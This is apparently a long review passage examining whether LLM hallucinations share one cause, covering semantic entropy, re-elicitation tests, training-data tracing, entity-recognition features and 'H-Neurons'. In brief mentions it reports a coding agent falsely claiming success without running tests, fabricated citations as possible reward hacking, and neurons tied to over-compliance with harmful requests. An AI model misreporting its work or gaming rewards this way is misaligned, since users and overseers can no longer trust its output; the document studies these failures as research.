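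### One process for true and false answers

The last argument for unity starts from how models generate text:

1. A language model produces every answer by calculating probabilities for the next token.
2. No step in that calculation compares the answer with the world.
3. A true answer and a false one therefore differ only in their relation to the world, and not in how the model produced them.
4. All false answers thus have the same cause, which is the way language models work.

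Leon Furze's *What are AI hallucinations?* presents a version of this argument for general readers. It cites the linguist Emily Bender, who regards all of a model's output as "probabilistically produced synthetic text", and philosophers who call that output "bullshit" because the system is indifferent to truth.

The first premise is equally true of correct answers, so it can't explain why models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong but often get Adam Kalai's wrong. The 2025 paper compares the premise to the observation that a human speaker "produces one word at a time", which is true of experts and of people who are guessing.

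In *Incentives or Ontology?*, a reply to OpenAI, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) defend a stronger version of the argument. They argue that hallucination is inevitable in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and that changing the incentives would change only the form it takes. In their view, a transformer represents which words occur together but not its own knowledge, so it can't detect when to abstain and can only learn to refuse in contexts that resemble those where refusals appeared in training.

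Results in the 2026 *Nature* paper count against this. Without instructions about scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, answered 16.0 per cent correctly and got 20.8 per cent wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told it that abstaining would earn nothing, it declined only 1.5 per cent. Its wrong answers rose to 76.7 per cent and its correct answers to 21.8 per cent. The model had been right on about 43 per cent of the questions it first chose to answer, but it was right on only about 9 per cent of the extra questions it then answered. So it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Even if refusal is only a learned pattern, as Ackermann and Emanuilov maintain, the pattern depended on something that distinguished likely errors from likely successes, which contradicts the third premise.

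Ackermann and Emanuilov's main evidence is a program they call a Licensing Oracle. It checks each proposed answer against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the answer fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. But such a program would block a false answer regardless of what caused it, so its success is not evidence of a single cause.

They also claim more specifically that a model invents material where its training data are sparse. Unlike the general argument, this could explain why some answers are false and others true. But it doesn't explain the misconception about the brain, which is common in the training data, or the vaccine summary, whose source gave the correct date.

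### What the errors still share

The narrower claim that some hallucinations share a cause survives these objections. Models often lack the information for an answer, pretraining leads them to produce plausible details anyway, and accuracy tests discourage developers from making them abstain. This explains guessed birthdays and the imaginary bookstore. It may also explain invented citations, if a model that fails to retrieve a real paper then guesses. DeepSeek-V3's changing dates fit the possible syndrome of unstable errors about obscure subjects, the best candidate so far for a homeostatic property cluster.

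The other failures don't fit the argument as well. A model that has read a misconception thousands of times may repeat it with high confidence, so a penalty for errors would not prevent the error. The outdated Olympics answer agreed with everything in the training data. The coding agent had the information it needed, because its log showed that it ran no tests. Training that rewarded reports of success might still have encouraged the false claim.

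Even when a model is guessing, abstaining is only a partial remedy. Liu and colleagues imagine a web agent whose internal picture of a page omits the "Submit" button. The agent fails its task even if it admits that it doesn't know how to proceed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* likewise treats statistical pressure, the limits of computation and training on human approval as complementary explanations, with different implications for what developers can fix.

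It is also not yet known how much of the guessing comes from missing knowledge and how much from rewards. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them in an experiment. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The study compares requests for obscure papers that exist with requests that no real paper could satisfy. A model is about equally unable to give a real reference in either case, but the honest reply is different. The study also examines whether fabrication changes with post-training and with the wording of the prompt, and whether the model's internal state changes as the reward explanation predicts.

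## Dividing hallucinations by what the model knows and how sure it is

Hallucinations that look alike may have different causes, and one way to find out is to ask the model again. An answer that changes between attempts, or improves when someone rewords the question, probably has a different cause from one that never changes. Since 2024, several research groups have divided hallucinations this way, by what a model appears to know and how sure it is of its answer.

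### Answers that change at random

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) studied answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which it called *confabulations*. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details, such as the random numbers the software uses to pick tokens. Given the same prompt asking for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

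To detect such errors, they measured how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, a quantity they call *semantic entropy*. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, letting it choose tokens at random according to their probabilities.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5, makes this judgment.
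3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and calculate the entropy of the groups.

If $P(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers with meaning *c* to a question *x*, then:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

When a model's probabilities aren't available, semantic entropy can be estimated from the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers name Portugal as the home of fado music, the semantic entropy is 0. It is 0.67 if six answers are G12C and four are G12D, and 2.30 if all ten answers have different meanings. Ordinary entropy is calculated over exact wordings, so it would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Grouping by meaning can still go wrong, as when the method treated 1998 and 1 October 1998 as conflicting dates for the launch of a television service.

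Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy scored a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary entropy and 50 per cent for chance.

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately excluded three other sources of error: false training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They argued that these produce a similar "symptom" by different mechanisms, and that combining them all under "hallucination" is unhelpful. But their experiments counted every wrong answer, whatever its cause. The experiments showed that arbitrary errors are common, but did not test whether those errors have a mechanism of their own. Farquhar and colleagues attribute arbitrary errors to a lack of knowledge, which is doubtful for a model that sometimes names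 the right target of sotorasib. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high semantic entropy could equally come from missing knowledge, poor calibration or a failure to pass information through the model.

Low semantic entropy is ambiguous too. In an example from *Semantic Energy* (2025), a model gives the same wrong answer five times, so the entropy is zero, as it would be if the answer were right. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such mistakes *self-consistent errors*, and counts a mistake as one only when fifteen random samples and the model's most probable answer all have the same wrong meaning. The misconception about the brain would often be a self-consistent error.

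### Errors despite knowledge

Semantic entropy measures how sure a model is, but not whether it could have given a better answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, treated these as separate questions. They defined hallucinations as factually incorrect outputs and sorted them into four types:

| | The model has the knowledge | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Certainty misalignment | Uninformed guess |
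| Low certainty | Hesitation | Informed hedging |

To find out what a model knows, Simhi and colleagues put factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, to three small models. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if all six attempts were right, and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. They set aside the remaining questions, fewer than 6 per cent. By this standard, the models knew about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and a third of those in Natural Questions.

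They then asked the known questions again with a different introduction, such as an instruction to be accurate, a hesitant plea for help, or a story about a student who only needs a pass mark. The models now got between 4 and 14 per cent wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had always named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after a request for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses it named the Arctic fox. (The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, so the introduction may not be the whole explanation.)

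A test based only on answers could misjudge what a model knows, so Simhi and colleagues checked it by intervening inside the models. They averaged the activations for correct answers and for hallucinated ones, then used the difference to shift the model's activations as it answered:

$$E' = E + \alpha\,(F - H)$$

Here *E* is the original activation, *F* and *H* are the averages for factual and hallucinated answers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. This technique, called *steering*, adds no facts, so it should help only when the model already has them. It corrected up to 22 per cent of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, but less than 8 per cent of those it made from ignorance.

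This is good evidence that the two groups differ, because the labels came from the models' answers while steering acts on their computation. But steering failed to correct most of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, so that group may have several causes. Part of the difference may also be that these errors are easier to correct, since a slight change to the computation may be enough to restore an answer that the model gave six times out of six with another prompt.

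Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most probable one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were above this threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty and still give the right one when the introduction changes. Methods that make a model abstain when it is uncertain did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on these high-certainty errors.

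### The re-elicitation test

Most research on hallucination doesn't separate these types. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, published by Hazel Kim and colleagues in October 2026, audits 91 papers from five leading conferences. Of these, 35 per cent define hallucination as confident error, 40 per cent as any factual error, 21 per cent as output that is unfaithful to a source, and 4 per cent as inconsistency. Only 23 per cent distinguish detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. In a small survey of 24 first authors, 23 said that the two should be distinguished, but only four had done so in their own work. Nineteen said it was important to categorize hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge, more than chose any other dimension.

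Kim and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations. They divide them with a *re-elicitation test*, which puts the same question to a model in many versions. The versions combine paraphrases that add no hints, differently worded instructions, and different settings for choosing tokens. If the model gets the original question wrong, the question receives one of three labels:

$$
\text{label}(Q)=\begin{cases}
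\text{semantic illusion} & \exists c:\ r(c)\ \text{is correct}\\
\text{expressed uncertainty} & \forall c:\ r(c)\ \text{is not correct, and}\ \exists c:\ r(c)\ \text{is uncertain}\\
\text{confabulation} & \forall c:\ r(c)\ \text{is wrong and not uncertain}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *c* is any version of the question, including the original, and $r(c)$ is the model's response to it. The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that Noah built it.

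The Nobel Prize question shows how the labels work. Suppose that three models give these answers:

| Version of the question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature? (original) | Haruki Murakami | Haruki Murakami | Haruki Murakami |
| Which writer did the Swedish Academy honour in 2023? | Jon Fosse | Haruki Murakami | Haruki Murakami |
| Who was the Nobel literature laureate for 2023? | Haruki Murakami | Annie Ernaux | "I don't know" |
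| **Label** | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

Model B's wrong answers can be labeled confabulation even if they don't match. If one more paraphrase produced Fosse's name, the labels of both B and C would change to semantic illusion.

Model C shows a problem with the scheme. A user who asked only the original question would have received a confident falsehood, which counts as a hallucination under Kim and colleagues' definition. The scheme still labels the case "expressed uncertainty" because of the model's reply to a version of the question that the user never saw.

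Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They assigned the labels twice, once with only instructions to answer and once with an added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". The scores and correction rates in the table are averages for the seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates.

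| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Mean hallucination score, no invitation | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Mean hallucination score, with invitation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Detected errors corrected, no invitation | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with invitation | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

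The methods corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they detected but at most 4 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about a fifth of the confabulations, but they too did better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often did not include the missing fact.

When invited to, the model expressed uncertainty in most of the cases where it had confabulated. It could admit ignorance in those cases but had not done so unprompted, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because their developers reward guessing.

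The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues call this a failure, because a detector can then look effective by flagging answers that aren't hallucinations. This criticism is fair when the answer itself expresses doubt. But the detectors were given only the original question, and nearly all the expressed uncertainty in the second round of labelling appeared only after the invitation. Many of the flagged answers may therefore have been confident falsehoods like Model C's, which a detector should catch. The scores also varied more between methods than between labels.

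### How far to trust the labels

The labels depend on which versions of a question researchers try. Kim and colleagues accept this, and note that further versions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. They recommend about ten paraphrases, because the resulting labels agree well with those from thirty (a kappa of about 0.8). But half of Llama's semantic illusions came out right in no more than 13 per cent of versions. If each paraphrase had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, ten of them would all fail about a quarter of the time:

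$$(1-0.13)^{10} \approx 0.25$$

Lucky guesses cause the opposite mistake. Simhi and colleagues ask, for example, which ocean contains the Java Trench. A model that picked one of the five oceans at random would have an 89 per cent chance ($1-0.8^{10}$) of being right at least once in ten attempts. Its error would then count as a semantic illusion, although it knew nothing about the trench. Requiring six right answers out of six largely avoids this mistake, but treating six wrong answers as ignorance creates another. *Inside-Out* (2025) found cases where a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked it above every wrong candidate.

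What a model can recall also depends on the conversation so far. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) selected questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then pressed it to accept a false answer until it did. When they repeated the question in the same conversation, Llama 3.2 3B was right in 16 of 46 cases, compared with 42 when the preceding conversation contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The differences for Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant. Llama's errors could be semantic illusions or confabulations, depending on whether a fresh conversation counts as another version of the question.

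The main result may also seem true by definition, because if a confabulation is an error that no rewording fixes, methods that reword the question are bound to fail. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the other versions of the question or the labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases. This answers the circularity objection well, but confabulations may still just be errors on the hardest questions, which any method would correct less often. Comparing the two types on equally obscure subjects would help settle this.

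These studies used small models, mostly with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, but Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar division in much larger ones. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the article up to the point where the fact appears. It counted as *known* if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions, two of which reversed the order of the fact. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

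GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded between 95 and 98 per cent of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they did not reason first. Among models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of those it had not encoded. Most of the leading models' errors on these facts therefore came from failures of recall. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so the finding may not hold for a private person's birthday.

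Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons. Rewording could still correct particular answers, as Kim and colleagues report, if it makes about as many others wrong. It would then be useful mainly for diagnosis, since nobody could tell in advance which wording to trust.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

The 2024 paper on semantic entropy and the 2026 paper on re-elicitation use "confabulation" for different errors, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both.

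| Error | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The sotorasib answer varies at random between right and wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| The model confidently repeats a misconception in every version | Excluded | Confabulation |
| The model gives a different wrong birthday each time, and is never right or uncertain | Confabulation | Confabulation |

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that are arbitrary, while Kim and colleagues require the error to persist in every version. Kim and colleagues chose the word partly because doctors use it for false accounts that fill gaps in a patient's memory. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* combines the two ideas by describing confabulation as answering without enough knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or inconsistent responses. The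 misconception would not fit this description, because the model gives the same answer every time.

A claim that a detector "catches confabulations" is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of the term. Semantic entropy is designed to detect errors that vary when a model answers the same question repeatedly, so it would miss many of the errors that Kim and colleagues call confabulations.

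### Tracing errors to the training data

The re-elicitation test gives the same label to a misconception learned from the web and a birthday that the model has never seen, provided that the model is confidently wrong in every version. Searching the training data could separate them. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, define a hallucination as a stated fact that conflicts with established knowledge or with the context provided. (In summaries, they also count true additions that the source doesn't support.) They sort hallucinations into three types:

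- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the training data contained the false claim, or a fact that the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one, and the model generalized too far.

They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models on nine tasks, including summaries, biographies, scientific references and computer code. A program split each response into single claims and checked them, for instance by looking up every software package in the official Python index. In case studies, they then searched large collections of training text for the false claims and the correct ones.

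Different tasks produced different types of hallucination. Models often named the wrong college for a US senator even though the correct one was in the training data, which is type A. They also named packages that don't exist, but those names had often appeared in the training text, which makes the errors type B even though they look like pure invention. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that hallucinations have no single cause.

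The types are weaker evidence about mechanisms than they may seem. A fact can be in the training data without the model having learned it, so a type A error could come from a failure to store the fact or to recall it. Developers also keep the training data of many models secret, including GPT-4's, so researchers studying those models can only use public collections as a substitute.

### Whether the subtypes pass the four tests

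Dividing hallucinations into errors made despite knowledge and errors from ignorance does better on the intervention test than treating them as a single kind. Steering, reasoning and the correction methods work in different ways, and each was more effective when the model appeared to have the knowledge. The two types also arise in different circumstances, as Craver also requires. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model failed to encode fell from 85 to 23 per cent as models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Failures of recall persist in the largest models, especially for rare facts and reversed questions.

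There is less evidence that findings carry over from one model, introduction or task to another. Kim and colleagues found the same gap in correction rates in both of their models, and a probe that Simhi and colleagues trained with one type of introduction worked almost as well with the others. But these results all concern short factual questions. Across the wider range of tasks Ravichander and colleagues studied, a model's hallucination rate in one domain was a poor predictor of its rate in another, and GPT-4's rate ranged from 4 to 86 per cent. Even on questions whose answers two models both knew, they mostly made different mistakes, with an overlap of 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical errors.

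It is also unclear how sharply the two types separate. Simhi and colleagues found few questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time. This gap resembles the "zone of rarity" that psychiatrists hoped to find between disorders. But they gave each model the same prompt six times. When Kim and colleagues varied the wording, models correctly answered at least one other version of more than 60 per cent of the questions they had first got wrong. Access to knowledge is probably a matter of degree, and the researcher's choice of prompts partly determines where the boundary falls.

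Behaviour alone can't show whether the errors within each type share a mechanism, since different faults inside a model could produce the same response to rewording. The tests of knowledge also don't cover some of the eight failures, such as the vaccine summary and the unrun test, which did not depend on what the model stored in its weights.

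## Whether one mechanism can be found inside the model

Researchers have also looked for a shared mechanism in the activations a model computes as it answers. Their two main candidates are features that indicate whether the model recognizes a name, and a tiny group of neurons whose activity predicts false answers.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes thousands of activations for every token. A *neuron* is one unit in a layer. A *feature* is a pattern across many activations that tends to appear with something recognizable, such as a famous name. To find features, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations $\mathbf{x}$ from as few patterns as it can:

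$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j a_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the pattern, or direction, of feature *j*, $a_j(\mathbf{x})$ is its strength, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero.

A probe can show that some internal activity correlates with hallucination, but not that it causes it. To test for causes, researchers can steer the model with a feature's direction. They can also use *activation scaling*, which multiplies the output of chosen neurons by a factor, such as 0 to silence them or 2 to amplify them.

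The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more likely to be hallucinated than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

Even a probe that scores highly may reveal little about how an error arose. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on the activations of a second model as it read the answers. One probe scored 0.894 on a mixture of tasks. Because the second model had not written the answers, the probe must have used clues in the text or the second model's own knowledge.

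### Recognizing a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied hallucinations that occur when someone asks a model for information it doesn't have. They asked two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they then compared how often it was active on the two groups of names:

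$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A score near 1 means the feature is active on almost all unknown names and almost no known ones. To find general features, the researchers ranked each feature by its worst score across the four subjects. The top-ranked feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and the song "Turquoise Submarine", while the top-ranked feature for known names was active on Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine".

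Steering showed that these features affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly every question. When they altered the weights so the model could no longer use that feature, it declined far fewer. In another example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer once they strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

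The features also affect recall. When the model answers a question about a player, components called attention heads carry facts from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the player was famous.

In 2025, Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. Its researchers used circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. According to the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, they found that the model declines to answer by default and that known-name features suppress this default. A hallucination could then occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model lacks the fact it needs. For example, a model asked for a paper by a well-known researcher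 might recognize the name, fail to recall a suitable title and make one up.

This is the best candidate so far for a mechanism behind errors from ignorance. It can explain why a model declines one question and invents an answer to another. It also fits Kalai and colleagues' account, in which pretraining produces the guess and post-training could teach the model to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in models that had only been pretrained, so post-training probably taught the models to use an existing signal to determine when to decline.

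This mechanism explains the other failures less well. A model that repeats the misconception about the brain recognizes the subject, and the model that wrote the vaccine summary had the right date in its input. Recognizing a name also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The forum post describes a model that confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when answering in Arabic, and steering worked on this false belief too.

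In another small model, Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature that distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature was also active on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Recognition and uncertainty may therefore involve different features, even within questions about names.

### Neurons that predict false answers

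Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, made a broader claim. They defined hallucinations as plausible but factually incorrect outputs, and looked for individual neurons that predict them:

1. Ask a model each of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions ten times. Keep 1,000 questions that it always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong without declining.
2. Measure how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output while the model produces the words of the answer.
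3. Train a probe on these contributions, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
4. Call a neuron an *H-Neuron* if its weight is positive, meaning that a larger contribution makes the probe more likely to predict a hallucination.

In all six models tested, the selected neurons made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total. The researchers then applied the probes to other general questions, biomedical questions (BioASQ), and questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. The table gives the percentage of answers classified correctly, with the result for the same number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets.

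| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
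| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The results are good evidence that the findings carry over from general knowledge to biomedicine, and usually to invented things. Gao and colleagues call the performance consistent, but Llama 3.1 8B is a clear exception on invented things, where its H-Neurons did worse than random neurons.

The training examples may also have narrowed what the probes detect. A model that gets a question wrong ten times out of ten probably lacks the knowledge to answer it, by a standard much like Simhi and colleagues'. The probes may therefore detect missing knowledge more than hallucination in general.

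Gao and colleagues next scaled the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon a correct answer when a user expressed doubt, and comply with harmful requests. The increase was not always steady, and larger models changed less. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy a request even at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model that invents an answer would be complying with the expectation that it answer.

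If this is right, the natural kind would be over-compliance rather than hallucination, because the same neurons affect behaviour that involves no false statement. One of the misleading passages makes false claims about Marie Curie, and a model counts as compliant if it goes along with them. But if hallucination is defined as unfaithfulness to a source, the model hallucinates when it contradicts the passage. Strengthening H-Neurons would therefore increase factuality hallucinations and reduce some faithfulness hallucinations, which also counts against a common cause under the intervention test.

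### Checking whether the neurons are special

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They counted the model as hallucinating on a question if none of its ten responses matched the reference answer. They were again able to detect hallucinations. In Gemma, a probe using eight of 348,160 neurons reached an AUROC of 0.974 on the biomedical questions but only 0.628 on Natural Questions.

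The particular neurons the probe selected mattered much less. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues examined across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. The penalty used in training pushes the probe to use as few neurons as possible, so it can keep one of two correlated neurons and ignore the other, and slightly different data could reverse the choice. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the selected neurons changed considerably. When they used a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons remained among the top-ranked.

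No neuron appeared in the selections for all three sets. General knowledge and biomedicine shared four, however, and chance alone would produce almost no overlap:

$$\frac{10 \times 8}{348{,}160} \approx 0.0002$$

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is partly shared.

The reported causal effect of silencing Gemma's H-Neurons is small and hard to interpret. Silencing them lowered the model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. If H-Neurons caused false answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy. The model may have declined to answer more often, which the scoring rules counted as wrong. But doubling the neurons' effect also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0 per cent. The experiment didn't check for general damage to the model, so it is weak evidence that these neurons cause hallucinations.

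### What a transfer table would show

The test for whether findings carry over can be set out as a table, with a row for each type of hallucination used to train a probe and a column for each type used to test it. In a simple case, each type shifts the activations by the same amount, though perhaps in a different direction, and random variation is equal in all directions. Let *c* be the cosine of the angle between two of these directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. If a probe scores $A_{\text{same}}$ on the type it was trained on, its expected score on the other type is:

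$$A_{\text{other}} = \Phi\left(c\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{same}})\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that scores 0.85 on its own type would give these results:

| Hypothesis | Cosine | Score on its own type | Score on another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Partly shared signal | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Separate signals | 0 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Some types of hallucination could also be more alike inside the model than others. Invented citations and imaginary shops might have nearly the same signal, while contradictory summaries have a different one. The table would then show a block of high scores for the related types and scores near 0.5 elsewhere.

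Cavus and colleagues published a real table for Gemma 3 4B:

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| BioASQ | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

All six transfer scores are above 0.5, so the signals are not entirely separate. The probe trained on Natural Questions did almost as well on TriviaQA as on its own questions, which is close to what we would expect from a single signal. The score of the probe trained on BioASQ fell much more on other datasets, so that probe probably relied mainly on something specific to biomedical questions. BioASQ and Natural Questions had no selected neurons in common, yet their probes transferred, so different neurons can carry the same signal.

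Such a table is evidence about signals, which may not be the mechanism itself. For example, a probe can transfer because false answers in both sets are more bluntly worded. It can also fail to transfer when the mechanism is the same but the model's normal level of activity differs between subjects.

### How detectors do on unfamiliar tasks

Transfer gets worse as tasks become less alike. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the H-Neuron search in six areas, including law, finance, moral reasoning and faults in code. Across five small models, the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within the same area to 0.563 in a different one. In the simple case above, that drop would correspond to a cosine of about 0.2. They conclude that hallucination is not a single mechanism, though a mistake in moral reasoning is not a hallucination under many definitions.

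Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven sets of questions to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the cause of the error. Probes trained on three sets of general factual questions worked on one another's questions, but those trained on biology and mathematics did not transfer well. Neither training a probe on six sets nor combining the six separate probes fixed the poor transfer to the seventh.

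"Orthogonal" in the title is an exaggeration, because it means at right angles. Most of the cosines were below 0.5, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of thousands of activations would have a cosine very close to 0. The directions for the block of related factual questions are better described as partly shared.

These studies mostly concern questions without a source document. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined answers that should follow supplied material. It used RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked hallucinations in answers to questions, summaries, and descriptions written from structured data. A leading detector, ReDeEP, scored between 0.73 and 0.75 on Llama 2 7B's responses. But 86 per cent of the descriptions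 contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the other responses, so a rule that flagged every description and nothing else scored 0.71. On each of the three tasks separately, ReDeEP scored only 0.40, 0.58 and 0.64.

When Dubanowska and colleagues trained hallucination detectors on one dataset, RAGTruth, and tested them on another, SQuAD, the overall scores were between 0.48 and 0.55. They recommend setting aside general detectors for now and studying narrower problems, such as whether a model recognizes a name.

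This is strong evidence against the detectors but weaker evidence against a shared mechanism. In the transfer table for the three RAGTruth tasks, a simple probe scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained on. A probe that barely works on one type of hallucination can't show whether another type has the same cause.

Another experiment shows how a real signal can seem to disappear. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tests three measures of the shape of a model's internal activity. *Hidden score* is the volume that the activations for a response span, *matrix entropy* is how evenly they spread over different directions, and *attention score* is how much each token attends to itself. The researchers introduced different kinds of fault into answers about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, counted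 them all as hallucinations, and ran the answers through Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each fault, with the three subjects combined.

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Contradictory repetitions | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

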